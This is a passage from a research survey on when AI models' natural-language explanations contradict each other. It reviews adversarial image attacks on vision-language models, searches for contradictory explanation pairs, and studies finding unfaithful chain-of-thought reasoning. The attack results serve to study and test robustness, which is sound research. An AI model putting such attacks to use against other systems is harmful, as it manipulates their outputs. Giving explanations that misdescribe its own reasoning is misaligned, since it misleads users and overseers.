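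*Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to captions in which only some words are fixed. Leaving words open often made the task harder. On a model called Show-Attend-and-Tell, one of the paper's two methods succeeded for 99.3% of complete captions, 91.5% with one word left open and 56.0% with three. Every fixed word depends on the words before it, so an open word makes all the later ones less certain.

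They also retested Show-and-Fool on Show-and-Tell with 5,000 targets, and it succeeded for only 65.9% of them. The retest used one fixed weight for the size of the change, whereas Chen and colleagues had searched for a weight that worked. This probably explains much of the gap between the two results. On Show-Attend-and-Tell, raising the penalty on large changes a hundredfold cut the success rate from 99.3% to 41.3%.

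Being able to adjust every pixel does not guarantee that a model can be made to output a chosen sentence. In a small test, only one of three models could be made to output a passive sentence, and none produced a caption with a relative clause. A contradictory explanation generated by a rule may be just as unlike anything the model has learned to output.

### Large vision-language models

More recent work applies targeted attacks to general-purpose models that answer questions about images. The results depend on whether the attacker wants an exact sentence or only a similar meaning, and on how much access the attacker has to the model.

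Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, required an exact character-by-character match and had full access to the models. They also tested whether an image altered for one question would still produce the target with a different question. The table gives average success rates over five target responses, with a budget of 16/255. The standard attack only makes the target more probable, while Attention Hijacking also makes the model rely more on the image than on the question as it writes.

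| Model | Method | Same question | Reworded question | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Standard | 69.2% | 52.0% | 23.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Attention Hijacking | 98.0% | 86.0% | 67.4% |
| InternVL-2.5 | Standard | 92.8% | 34.1% | 3.5% |
| InternVL-2.5 | Attention Hijacking | 97.8% | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Standard | 26.8% | 12.2% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Attention Hijacking | 88.0% | 79.0% | 66.2% |

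Another target was "No, there is nothing in the image", which is similar to what a search for contradictory explanations would use. At the same budget, the attack succeeded for every original question and for 95.6% of other questions about the same image. Unaltered images scored 22% on this test, so the measure probably counts more than exact matches.

An image that makes the model output the same sentence for every question is a poor test of explanations, even though it is a strong result for an attacker. If the model outputs "there is no dog in the image" even when asked about the weather, the sentence no longer gives a reason for an answer.

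Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector*, had the opposite aim of changing the answer to one question, such as the colour of a pedestrian's coat, while leaving the answers to unrelated questions as they were. They altered the images using other, publicly available models. On the 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT, the version of the attack designed to protect unrelated content produced the chosen wrong answer for 52.4% of 1,065 images. The model answered 83.4% of the unrelated questions correctly, down from 100% before the change. The study did not target explanations.

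Researchers without access to the model under attack usually settle for output that is similar in meaning to the target text. In *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026) used open models to alter 1,000 images within a budget of 16/255, then showed the images to fourteen other models. A language model rated how similar each caption was to the target text, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success. The success rate was 67% on GPT-4.1 and LLaVA-1.5, 43% on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 12% on GPT-5.6 Luna. Current models are still vulnerable, but to very different degrees. A search for the exact words of an explanation would succeed less often at the same budget.

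In the strictest setting, the attacker can only submit images and read the replies. Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, worked in this setting and altered up to four of 49 regions of each image. They define success as an exact match with the target text but mainly report similarity scores. For the target "Unknown", the average similarity on four open models was between 0.80 and 0.88, compared with 0.37 to 0.52 for unaltered images. The averages lie just above 0.8 largely because the search stops when the similarity passes that number. Their other targets were also short, such as "I do not know". A single set of changes that had to work for all inputs was harder to find and scored lower.

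Replacing a model's image encoder, the part that turns pixels into numbers for the language model, can help defend against altered images. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), attacks meant to produce a chosen caption succeeded nearly 100% of the time on LLaVA with its original encoder. Specially trained encoders suppressed these attacks, and the model still produced good captions.

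### Saying there is a cat, or seeing one

Making a model output a chosen sentence is easier than changing everything it reports about the image. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) mentions an earlier attack that made LLaVA output a fixed string 94% of the time at a budget of 4/255. The same budget was not enough to make the model consistently assert a false fact.

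One experiment compared two ways of altering an image, using Qwen3-VL and 469 pairs of images, such as a dog and a cat. The first method altered the dog picture until the model named a cat as the main object. The second altered the dog picture so that its encoding resembled the cat picture's, region by region, without using the model's output. An attempt counted as a success only if the model named the cat, confirmed that there was a cat and denied that there was a dog, in three separate conversations.

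At 4/255, the second method passed this test for 38.2% of pairs. The first method passed for about 24% and did no better with a budget four times as large. It was good at making the model produce the target name, but the model often still confirmed the dog. On videos, the second method succeeded for 35.9% of pairs even when each colour value could change by only one level. GPT-5.6 Sol judged all the responses, and Zhang and colleagues did not check its judgements against human ones.

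Many attacks succeeded only in part. With the second method, the model confirmed the cat for 80.6% of the image pairs, more than twice as many as passed the full test. Its descriptions often merged the two pictures into one plausible scene that appeared in neither. In one case, the cat from the target picture lay on the sunlit stone steps from the original.

### When do explanations of two images contradict each other?

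The two explanations in the Husky example contradict each other only because they describe the same image. If the second one describes an altered image, whether they conflict depends on what the alteration did.

Let $e_1$ be the explanation that the model gives for the original image $x$, and $e_2$ the one it gives for the altered image $x'$. Suppose that $e_1$ and $e_2$ cannot both be true of the same image. If the alteration doesn't change whether $e_1$ is true, at least one of the explanations must be wrong. If both were right, $e_1$ would be true of $x$ and therefore also of $x'$, so $e_1$ and $e_2$ would both be true of $x'$, which is impossible. The same argument works if the alteration doesn't change whether $e_2$ is true.

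If a photograph shows a dog beside a bench, erasing the bench leaves "there is a dog" true, so an explanation that there is no dog is wrong. Erasing the dog instead makes "there is a dog" false and "there is no dog" true, so the model may be right about both the original and the edited image.

Removing an object is a standard way to change the correct answer. *BEAF* (2024) describes a test that erases objects from photographs and asks questions such as "Is there a cat in this image?" before and after. The edit must be thorough, because a leftover tail would suggest that a cat had been there. A model that repeats its first explanation after the edit is wrong. Current models often make this mistake. In *MissingBench-Verified* (2026), nine deployed models detected that an essential part of an object was missing in only 40% to 70% of edited images, though they scored 94% to 100% on the originals.

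Keeping the pixel changes small avoids the problem if truth depends on what a person can see. The dog is still visible, so "there is no dog" is false of both versions. However, the model receives an encoding of the image. After a successful attack of the kind Zhang and colleagues describe, that encoding resembles the encoding of a cat image, so "there is a cat" describes the model's input quite well. The error then comes from how the model encodes images rather than how it explains its answers.

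A tester can separate the two faults by keeping the altered image as the new context and asking the model about it again. Suppose the model explains one answer with "there is no dog in the image" and another with "there is a dog on the steps". Both explanations are about the same pixels, so they contradict each other whether or not the alteration preserved the scene. If every explanation includes "there is no dog in the image", the model has misread the image but its explanations are consistent. The method that only forced an output might well produce contradictory pairs, since the model often still reported the original object. Zhang and colleagues asked for short answers and descriptions rather than reasons, so their results do not measure how often this would happen.

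### Synonyms and missing objects

Yeh and colleagues attacked models that answer questions about images and explain their answers. They changed the question in one set of tests and the image in another. All the models were built on DistilGPT2, a small language model, and received images through a separate encoder. The tests used VQA-X, which contains the human explanations that Park and colleagues collected, and A-OKVQA, a collection of about 25,000 questions with answers and reasons.

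The attack on questions swaps words for near-synonyms, but a high measured similarity to the original does not guarantee the same meaning. In one example, "Is this at an event?" became "Is this at an invitational?", which is a narrower question because an invitational is usually a sports competition. The model answered "no", which could be correct, but its reason was "There are no people in the picture", and the photograph showed people in costume. When the question was "Is this at an events?", the model had mentioned people dressed up and talking on phones. The image is the same in both cases, so the two explanations do contradict each other.

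The attack did not aim for that result, and its scores, which compare the model's explanations with human-written ones, do not count contradictions. The synonym attack lowered one measure of word overlap by 4% on VQA-X and another by 1.9% on A-OKVQA, compared with a simpler attack that makes one noun plural. Contradictions can lower these scores, but so can vague, irrelevant or unusually worded explanations. When "clean" became "neat" in a question about a room, the model still answered "yes" but explained, "There is a toilet and a sink," which is a bad reason but does not contradict any other.

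The attack on images erases an object and fills the gap with a plausible background. The table compares it with two attacks, DR and SSP, that add noise to the whole image. Higher scores for correctness and context mean better explanations.

| Dataset | Attack | Correctness | Context | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-X | DR | 2.79 | 3.11 | 74.1% |
| VQA-X | SSP | 2.72 | 3.01 | 72.6% |
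| VQA-X | Object removal | 2.20 | 2.47 | 70.1% |
| A-OKVQA | DR | 2.22 | 2.69 | 36.8% |
| A-OKVQA | SSP | 2.26 | 2.77 | 38.7% |
| A-OKVQA | Object removal | 1.93 | 2.35 | 33.3% |

Removing an object lowers every score more than noise does. The comparison includes no scores for unaltered images, so it doesn't show the total drop in scores from each attack.

### Does removing the object guarantee a lower score?

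The rule for choosing which object to erase makes these scores hard to interpret. Let $S_I$ be the objects in the image, $S_{QA}$ those that the question or answer mentions, and $S_E$ those that the human explanation mentions. Yeh and colleagues erase an object from the set

$$S_E \cap (S_I \setminus S_{QA}).$$

The erased object is always one that appears in the human explanation but not in the question or answer. Yeh and colleagues do not describe writing new explanations for the edited images. If the original explanations remain the standard, they mention an object that is no longer in the image.

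Suppose the question is "Is this an old photo?" and the human explanation is "The man is wearing modern clothing." The attack erases the man. A model may now answer "no" because the colours are vibrant. That explanation is correct, but it scores low because it shares almost no words with the human one. A model that repeats the sentence about the man gets a perfect score, even though he is no longer in the image.

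Erasing an object need not lower the score for every image, since the human explanation may give several reasons, or the model may never have mentioned the object. In the published example behind this case, the human explanation also mentions crisp, vibrant colours, and that part remains true after the edit. But on average, even a model that described every edited image perfectly should lose points. The noise attacks don't erase the objects that the human explanations mention, so they don't lower scores in this way. Some of the gap between 2.20 and 2.72 on VQA-X therefore comes from the test itself, but the published scores aren't enough to determine how much.

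The drop in correct answers is more informative, because the edit removes no object mentioned in the question or answer. But the erased object may have been good evidence for the answer. When asked whether a photograph showed the ocean, a model answered no, with the explanation that a dog was running in the water. After the dog was erased, it answered yes and cited large green trees and a lake, which suggest the opposite answer.

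The individual examples are better evidence than the averages. After an edit erased the man from the photograph, the model said the photograph was not old because "It is in black and white." This was false both before and after the edit, since the photograph was in colour throughout, and even if true it would be a poor reason for calling a photograph recent. A fairer test would erase objects that the human explanation doesn't mention, or have people write new explanations for the edited images.

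### A repair that adds knowledge

Yeh and colleagues also tried to make the models less sensitive to synonyms. They had GPT-4o write a short statement of relevant knowledge and gave it to the model along with the question. They then trained the model on this longer input until its accuracy returned to the original level.

For the question about the neat room, the added text, written by GPT-4o, defined cleanliness as the absence of dirt, dust or clutter. The model's explanation changed from one about the toilet and sink to "there is no dirt or clutter on the floor". For the invitational, the added text described events as organised gatherings of people, and the model now answered "yes", explaining that people were dressed up. Yeh and colleagues report better explanation scores on both datasets.

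However, the added text in these examples explains "clean" and "event", the words in the original questions, rather than their replacements, "neat" and "invitational". In another example, GPT-4o wrote a statement about dresses for "Does the dress have sleeves?", and the model received it with "Does the gown have sleeves?" The repair seems to give the model a hint about the word that the attack removed. A deployed system would receive only the altered question, so the published gains may overstate how well the repair would work in practice.

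The statements can also be irrelevant to the question. For one question about a dress, GPT-4o wrote about the dress that became famous in 2015 because people disagreed about its colours. The repair also addresses only changes to the question. General knowledge about events or cleanliness would not help a model detect that someone had erased a person from the photograph.

### Tests on larger models

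Yeh and colleagues left large vision-language models to future work. Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar (2025), in *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations*, tested five such models on edited images, but they expected the explanations to change. In their method, the model answers a question and explains its answer, and an image editor then alters a visual feature that the explanation mentions. If the model gave a yellow traffic light as its reason, for example, the editor makes the light green. The model then answers the same question about the new image.

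A language model assigns a score of 1 if the new answer fits the edit and the new explanation acknowledges it, and 0 otherwise. Over 120 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average score, 0.674, and Llama 3.2 Vision had the lowest, 0.435.

This design avoids the main problem with the object removal test because it compares the new explanation with the edit instead of an outdated human explanation. But an answer can have more than one good reason. One of the sample edits replaces a doctor's stethoscope with headphones. If the person still wears a white coat, "doctor" remains a sensible answer, but a judge that accepts only a new occupation would mark it wrong. Scores also depend heavily on which model picks out the features and judges the results. When Qwen3-235B replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro in both roles, the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.674 to 0.555, a drop about as large as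 its lead over Qwen 2.5 VL, the second-best model.

Much smaller changes can also affect large models. According to *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash often changed their answers when the image shifted by a few pixels or the question was reworded without changing its meaning. The study compared only answers, but because such a shift removes nothing from the scene, any incompatible explanations it produced would be real contradictions.

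## How often do models contradict their own explanations?

Camburu and colleagues made the earliest count. They tested the e-SNLI model that predicts its label from the explanation alone, starting a search from each of the 9,824 instances in the test set.

The search found 1,044 contradictory pairs. Many of them contained the same two explanations and differed only in the new hypothesis, and removing these duplicates left 540. Because 82 of the 100 hypotheses in their sample were realistic, Camburu and colleagues estimated the number of realistic pairs, and the rate, as

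$$0.82 \times 540 \approx 443, \qquad \frac{443}{9{,}824} \approx 4.51\%.$$

With a sample of 100, the true share of realistic hypotheses could plausibly be between 73% and 88%, which would put the rate between 4.0% and 4.9%.

In one of the pairs, the premise is "A family walking with a soldier". For the hypothesis "A group of people strolling", the model outputs entailment with the explanation "A family is a group of people." For "A group of people walking down a street", it outputs contradiction with the explanation "A family is not a group of people."

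In another pair, the premise describes two women and a man sitting. When the hypothesis has three women shopping at a mall, the model correctly outputs contradiction, with the explanation that there are "either two women and a man or three women". When the hypothesis is "Three women are sitting down eating", it outputs neutral, with the explanation "Two women and a man are three women."

### Looking for contradictions by hand

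Camburu and colleagues also read the model's explanations to see whether a person would notice contradictions without a search. They tried this in three ways and found no contradictions.

They read the explanations for the first 50 test instances, but these covered so many subjects that few could have conflicted. They then picked out explanations that mentioned women, snowboarding or prisoners, because the search had found contradictions about all three. They read 20 of the 1,150 explanations about women and all 16 about snowboarding. Only one explanation mentioned a prisoner, so there was no other to compare it with.

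Finally, they tried hypotheses from earlier research that had caused other models to predict the wrong label. For the premise "A bird is above water" and the hypothesis "A swan is above water", the model wrote the explanation "Not all birds are a swan." When the two sentences were swapped, it wrote "A swan is a bird." It also handled "child" and "toddler" correctly.

Camburu and colleagues conclude that the model does not contradict itself often. That is probably true of ordinary use, but the scans were too small to show how rare contradictions are. The 20 explanations about women form 190 possible pairs, while all 1,150 explanations form about 660,000. Most of these explanations also had different premises, so only general claims such as "A woman is a person" could have conflicted. The scans therefore provide little evidence of how often the model would contradict itself if a user asked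 many questions about one scene.

The 4.51% is the success rate of a search that aimed at contradictions and often tried dozens of targets for one explanation, so it is not an answer to that question either. The chance that a user would come across a contradiction by accident must be much lower.

### Three later models

Jang and colleagues ran their version of the search on three models that write better explanations. NILE does natural language inference, CAGE answers common-sense questions, and WT5-base, which has 220 million parameters, does both. The common-sense questions came from Cos-E, where each question has three possible answers and a human explanation of the right one.

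They reported two rates. The success rate is the share of test instances for which the search finds at least one contradictory pair. The hit rate is the share of target explanations that the model actually produces. In symbols,

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{N_c}{N}, \qquad \text{hit rate} = \frac{|\mathcal{I}_s|}{|\mathcal{I}_e|},$$

where $N$ is the number of test instances and $N_c$ the number with at least one contradiction. Here $\mathcal{I}_e$ contains the targets for the whole test set, and $\mathcal{I}_s$ contains the ones that the model produced. The last column of the table gives human ratings of the explanations, from 0 to 1.

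| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | Success rate | Hit rate | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NILE | e-SNLI | 90.7% | 3.13% | 2.27% | 0.80 |
| WT5-base | e-SNLI | 90.6% | 12.88% | 1.70% | 0.76 |
| CAGE | Cos-E | 61.4% | 0.42% | 0.06% | 0.43 |
| WT5-base | Cos-E | 65.1% | 0.95% | 0.12% | 0.55 |

On e-SNLI, the search succeeded four times as often for WT5-base as for NILE, although the two models were equally accurate. But NILE had the higher hit rate, so its low success rate may mean only that the rules produced far fewer targets from its explanations. If NILE had about as many hits per successful instance as WT5-base, it had roughly 16,000 targets, compared with 88,000 for WT5-base.

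The rates on Cos-E are low for a different reason, because there the search could change only the two wrong options. The rules produced about 12 targets per question for WT5-base, slightly more than on e-SNLI. The search still succeeded sometimes. For example, when the options for what people do when they admit their mistakes included "act irresponsibly", WT5-base chose it and explained that people who admit their mistakes act irresponsibly.

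The rates exclude unnatural inputs, but the standard for what counted as unnatural differed between the datasets. For e-SNLI, Jang and colleagues reduced the results by the share of hypotheses they had judged unnatural in samples of 50 (20% for NILE and 16% for WT5-base). For Cos-E, a program rejected an option only if it repeated the correct answer or was a very common word such as "the", which removed one case for WT5-base and none for CAGE. This test is lenient, since "good at" would pass as a possible answer to what people call someone who is good at sports.

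### Ten days against forty minutes

Jang and colleagues also ran the original rules on WT5-base. They did not try them on the other models because the search took too long.

| | e-SNLI, old rules | e-SNLI, new rules | Cos-E, old rules | Cos-E, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 days | 40 minutes | 2.5 days | 5 minutes |
| Targets | 24 million | 88,000 | 5 million | 11,000 |
| Hits | 384 | 1,494 | 5 | 13 |
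| Hit rate | 0.0016% | 1.70% | 0.0001% | 0.12% |
| Success rate | 2.19% | 12.88% | 0.32% | 0.95% |

On e-SNLI, the old rules needed about 62,500 targets for each hit, and the new ones needed 59. The old rules averaged more than 2,400 targets per instance, compared with about 60 for "Dog is a type of animal". Longer explanations probably fit several templates at once, and each match adds its own set of targets.

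With the new rules, the search found more contradictions from far fewer targets, partly because these rules can introduce new words. One premise describes two hussars on horseback, and the original hypothesis calls them professional riders. The search proposed "Two amateur riders are riding horses", and WT5-base generated the explanation "Hussars are amateur riders." The old rules could not have added the word "amateur".

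Both sets of rules also produce some false contradictions, and Jang and colleagues don't estimate what share of the contradictions are false under either set. The real improvement may therefore be larger or smaller than the sixfold rise in the success rate.

### Why 4.51% and 12.88% are not comparable

The two best-known figures, 4.51% for the older model and 12.88% for the newer one, are calculated differently, so they don't show that the newer model contradicts itself almost three times as often. The 4.51% is the number of contradictory pairs divided by the number of test instances, so an instance with three pairs counts three times, whereas it counts once in the 12.88%.

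For the old rules on WT5-base, the search found 384 pairs, equal to 3.9% of 9,824, but only 2.19% of instances had at least one pair. For the new rules, the pair count was 1,494, or 15.2% of 9,824.

| Model | Rules | Pairs per 100 instances | Instances with at least one pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camburu and colleagues' model | Old | 4.5 | Not reported |
| WT5-base | Old | 3.9 | 2.19% |
| WT5-base | New | 15.2 | 12.88% |

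Under the old rules, the two models have similar rates (4.5 and 3.9), so most of the apparent increase comes from the new rules and the way of counting. This comparison is only approximate, because the two searches used different reverse models and different people judged whether the hypotheses were realistic.

### Do better explanations contradict each other less?

Jang and colleagues conclude that higher-quality explanations do not necessarily mean fewer contradictions. They point to Cos-E, where WT5-base's explanations were rated higher than CAGE's (0.55 against 0.43), but the success rate was also higher for WT5-base (0.95% against 0.42%).

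Jang and colleagues asked three crowd workers to rate whether each of 200 explanations per model justified the answer. The choices were "no", "weak no", "weak yes" and "yes", which counted as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. At first, many workers simply ticked "yes", and on Cos-E their agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.06). The researchers then added test questions with known answers and discarded the work of anyone who failed them, which raised the kappa to 0.34.

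The difference in contradictions is less certain than the difference in ratings. The Cos-E test set has 950 questions, so the two success rates correspond to nine questions for WT5-base and four for CAGE, a gap that chance could easily produce. On e-SNLI, the pattern was the opposite, and NILE had both the better rating and the lower success rate. These experiments are therefore weak evidence for the general point, though it is still plausible because a rater who sees one explanation at a time cannot notice that it contradicts another.

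### Reversed questions for large models

All these models are much smaller than the ones people use today. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) tested 15 large models released in 2024 and 2025, along with one that had not been trained to follow instructions. They gave every model the same 4,834 pairs of questions rather than searching for contradictions. The two questions in each pair differed only in the order of the things compared. One pair asked whether Lota in Chile has a larger area than Buffalo in New York, and whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. A consistent model must answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other.

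The questions covered 29 kinds of facts, such as the length of books, the release dates of films and the location of towns. Arcuschin and colleagues left out well-known examples to make the questions harder. They prompted the model to reason step by step before answering and collected ten responses to each question.

Suppose a model answers one question correctly a share $a$ of the time, where the right answer is "yes", and the reversed question correctly a share $b$ of the time, where the right answer is "no". If it always gives one of these two answers, the number of "yes" answers among the 20 responses is

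$$10a + 10(1-b) = 10 + 10(a-b).$$

Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair only if $a$ and $b$ differed by at least 0.5, which means at least 15 identical answers out of 20, where a consistent model gives ten. The model also had to lean towards the same answer by at least five percentage points across all questions of that kind. This second condition excludes many isolated mistakes, but it can exclude real contradictions that go against the model's general tendency.

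The table shows the nine models with the highest rates. Another language model sorted the flagged pairs by how the reasoning differed, and a pair can appear in several columns.

| Model | Flagged pairs | Changed facts | Switched arguments | Flipped answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 51.2% | 78.3% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 67.2% | 44.6% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 76.2% | 28.1% | 45.6% |
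| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | 99.1% | 19.1% | 25.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (no instruction training) | 3.25% | 73.0% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 35.8% | 76.4% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% | 88.2% | 41.2% | 17.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | 14.3% | 7.9% | 93.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% | 68.3% | 21.7% | 31.7% |

The remaining results were all below 0.5%, including DeepSeek R1 at 0.37%, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.14%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.04% when it could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning before its reply. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose to 0.25%. Its rate was lower at the shorter limit partly because it declined to answer more often. At that limit, at least one of its ten responses gave no clear answer for 27.1% of the questions, compared with 6.5% at the longer limit.

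### How the reasoning changes

Arcuschin and colleagues flagged pairs by their answers, so not every flagged pair contains contradictory explanations. The contradiction is clearest when the model changes its facts. When asked whether *The Great Hunt* is longer than *House of Leaves*, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave *The Great Hunt* more than 800 pages in seven of ten responses. When the question was reversed, it gave the same book about 600 pages every time. *House of Leaves* stayed at around 700 pages, so the answer was usually "yes" in both directions.

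Some of these facts are guesses. When asked directly when the Tamil film *Puratchikkaaran* came out, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on gave dates from 1987 to 2013. When asked to compare it with the 1999 film *Taal*, the model answered "yes" 48 times out of 50, placing *Puratchikkaaran* before or after 1999 depending on the order of the question.

In other pairs, the facts stay the same but the argument changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often answered "no" again, this time on the grounds that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. In some responses about two Californian postcodes, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the rule that US postcodes increase from west to east,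 but for the reversed question it gave the opposite rule.

When a model flips its answer, its two explanations may still agree. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly worked out that Qabu Shamsiyah lies north of Deir Huwayt, then gave the wrong answer to whether it lies to the south. The only contradiction is between that answer and its explanation. This was by far the most common pattern for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning. Only 14.3% of its flagged pairs involved changed facts, or about 0.3% of all pairs, compared with about 7% of all pairs for GPT-4o-mini. These estimates are rough because judges agreed only moderately on the categories.

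The high rates are fairly reliable. GPT-4o-mini's rate stayed between 12.7% and 13.7% at three levels of sampling randomness. When Arcuschin and colleagues collected 100 responses per question for the models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still met the criteria.

The very low rates are harder to interpret because some questions are ambiguous. One author checked 300 pairs that had passed the automatic filters and judged 2% ambiguous, which would be about 97 pairs in the full set. None of the results below 0.5% involved more than about two dozen flagged pairs, so ambiguous questions could account for many of them. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually answered "yes" both when asked whether Mérida is smaller than Pavlohrad and when asked the reverse. Mérida's area is listed as 27 square kilometres on the Spanish Wikipedia and 59 on the English one.

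### What is known about current models?

Several other studies tested large models for related kinds of inconsistency, but most counted inconsistent answers rather than explanations. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, models compared the dates of 20 people or events, two at a time. The score estimated the share of comparisons that would have to be reversed to get a consistent order. It ranged from 1.1% to 13.7% for GPT-4o across three sets, 1.1% to 9.5% for DeepSeek-R1, and 23% to 56% for the much smaller Qwen2-7B.

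More recent models still change their answers when only the order changes. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) reports that swapping the two items in a comparison changed GPT-5.6 Terra's answer for 6.7% to 18.6% of pairs, depending on the condition. The range was 9.8% to 23.9% for Qwen3.7-max and 27.8% to 54.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Random sampling may explain part of the result for GPT-5.6 Terra, but the other two ran at a temperature of zero, which removes most randomness. These rates are higher than those in the reversed-question test partly because a single changed answer was enough to count. They don't show whether the models' reasons would have contradicted each other.

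An explanation can also conflict with the model's answer to a different question. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that says sparrows can fly because "all birds can fly", but answers "no" when asked whether penguins can fly. A search that compares explanations with each other would miss this conflict if the model gave no explanation for its second answer.

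Models that reason before they reply can contradict their reasoning trace in the explanation they give the user. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, found such conflicts in all the open reasoning models they tested, including versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. In one example, the correct result's absence from the options is attributed to a typing error in the reasoning trace, but the reply presents option A as correct. The conflicts became more common when the prompt told the model to skip its reasoning or keep it short. Yang and colleagues used fixed prompts and did not search for inputs.

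*Cross-Examiner* uses the method closest to a two-step search, deriving its follow-up questions from the model's own explanation. In one example, a guest at a charity dinner donates items for auction and another hands out flyers. The model explains that the donor is giving items, but names the other guest as the one giving. One follow-up question is "Is donating items giving?" The main experiment used only 20 starting questions and an older model, Flan-UL2. It measured the quality of the follow-up questions rather than how often the model contradicted itself.

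As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a search like that of Camburu and colleagues on a current large language model. Exact matching is probably a greater obstacle than computation. Current models word their explanations more freely than the models trained on e-SNLI, so a search that accepted only exact matches could yield a rate near zero even if the model often contradicted itself. The amount of computation is unlikely to have prevented such a search. With the newer rules, checking the targets for the e-SNLI test set takes about 88,000 runs, fewer than the 96,680 responses that Arcuschin and colleagues collected from each model, though training a reverse model would require more.

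## What does a contradictory pair show about the model?

A contradictory pair shows that something went wrong but does not identify the fault. Camburu and colleagues argue that the model must have made a bad decision, given an unfaithful explanation (one that misdescribes how it reached its answer), or both.

To see why, suppose both explanations in the Husky example are faithful. The model then based one answer on there being a dog in the image and the other on there being no dog. One of these claims is false, so the model based one answer on a falsehood. Anyone who defends both decisions has to accept that at least one of the explanations is unfaithful.

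The argument does not reveal which fault occurred. Suppose the photograph shows a poodle. Any of these processes could have produced the same answers and the same explanations:

| What the model did | Explanations | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Detected the dog when asked about an animal, but missed it when asked about a Husky | Both faithful | Bad for the Husky question |
| Detected the poodle both times and answered "No" because it is not a Husky | Unfaithful for the Husky question | Both sound |
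| Guessed both answers from the wording of the questions | Both unfaithful | Both bad |

Camburu and colleagues use the missed dog to show that a contradiction does not prove any explanation unfaithful. The correctly rejected poodle shows that a contradiction does not prove that the model decided badly either. Checking the answers doesn't help, because "Yes" and "No" are correct in every row.

What a contradictory pair shows also depends on whether the model produces its answer before or after its explanation. In the e-SNLI model that Camburu and colleagues tested, the label comes from the explanation alone, so a decision based on "A family is not a group of people" is bad, whatever led the model to generate that sentence. If a model answers first and explains afterwards, the answer may have had a good basis that the explanation left out.

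### Did the input suggest the explanation?

Before choosing between the two faults, a tester should check whether the new input contains the target explanation's words, since that could be a simpler cause of the contradiction. Suppose a premise describes a man reading on a beach, and the model's explanation for one answer is "The man is at the beach." The search then finds a hypothesis containing "not at the beach", and the model's new explanation is "The man is not at the beach." The model may have just copied the phrase, as it would if the prompt began with "repeat after me".

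The tester can reword the hypothesis as "The man is far from the sea" to see whether the contradiction still occurs without the phrase. The tester can also insert a different false phrase, such as "not reading". If the model then explains that the man is not reading, its explanations follow the wording of the hypothesis regardless of the premise. A copied explanation is still false, but it points to a tendency to treat statements in the input as true, rather than to a specific problem with beaches.

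Some published pairs cannot be the result of copying a negation. Jang and colleagues found one for a premise about a man riding a dirt bike through the air. For the hypothesis "A man is on a motorbike", WT5-base output entailment and gave the explanation "A dirt bike is a motorbike." For "The man is riding a motorbike", it output contradiction and gave the explanation "A dirt bike is not a motorbike." The second hypothesis means almost the same as the first and contains no "not" for the model to copy.

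### Is the input too strange?

Roughly a fifth of the hypotheses the two teams checked by hand were unrealistic. The two-fault argument still applies to them, but a model's response to garbled text may reveal little about how it handles ordinary questions. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) warn that unnatural text can trigger unrelated behaviour such as refusals, and that changes in spacing or punctuation can alter a prediction.

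The remedy is to correct the grammar, write several natural versions of the input and run them all. If the contradiction disappears, the pair shows that the model is fragile, but not that it gives conflicting reasons in normal use.

### Could one input produce the contradiction by itself?

A model that samples its output may contradict itself when run twice on the same input, so a contradiction between two inputs may come from sampling rather than from the change of question. To rule this out, the tester has to run both inputs many times and check whether outputs contradict each other more often across the two inputs than within either one.

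Let $a$ be the share of runs in which the model mentions a dog when asked about an animal, and $b$ the share when asked about a Husky. Suppose that it reports no dog in all the other runs. The probability that two independent runs contradict each other is

$$2a(1-a), \qquad 2b(1-b), \qquad a(1-b) + b(1-a)$$

for two runs of the animal question, two runs of the Husky question, and one run of each. The last quantity exceeds the average of the other two by exactly $(a-b)^2$. The numbers in this table are invented:

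| Invented model | $a$ | $b$ | Within the animal question | Within the Husky question | Across the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.20 | 25.5% | 32.0% | 71.0% |
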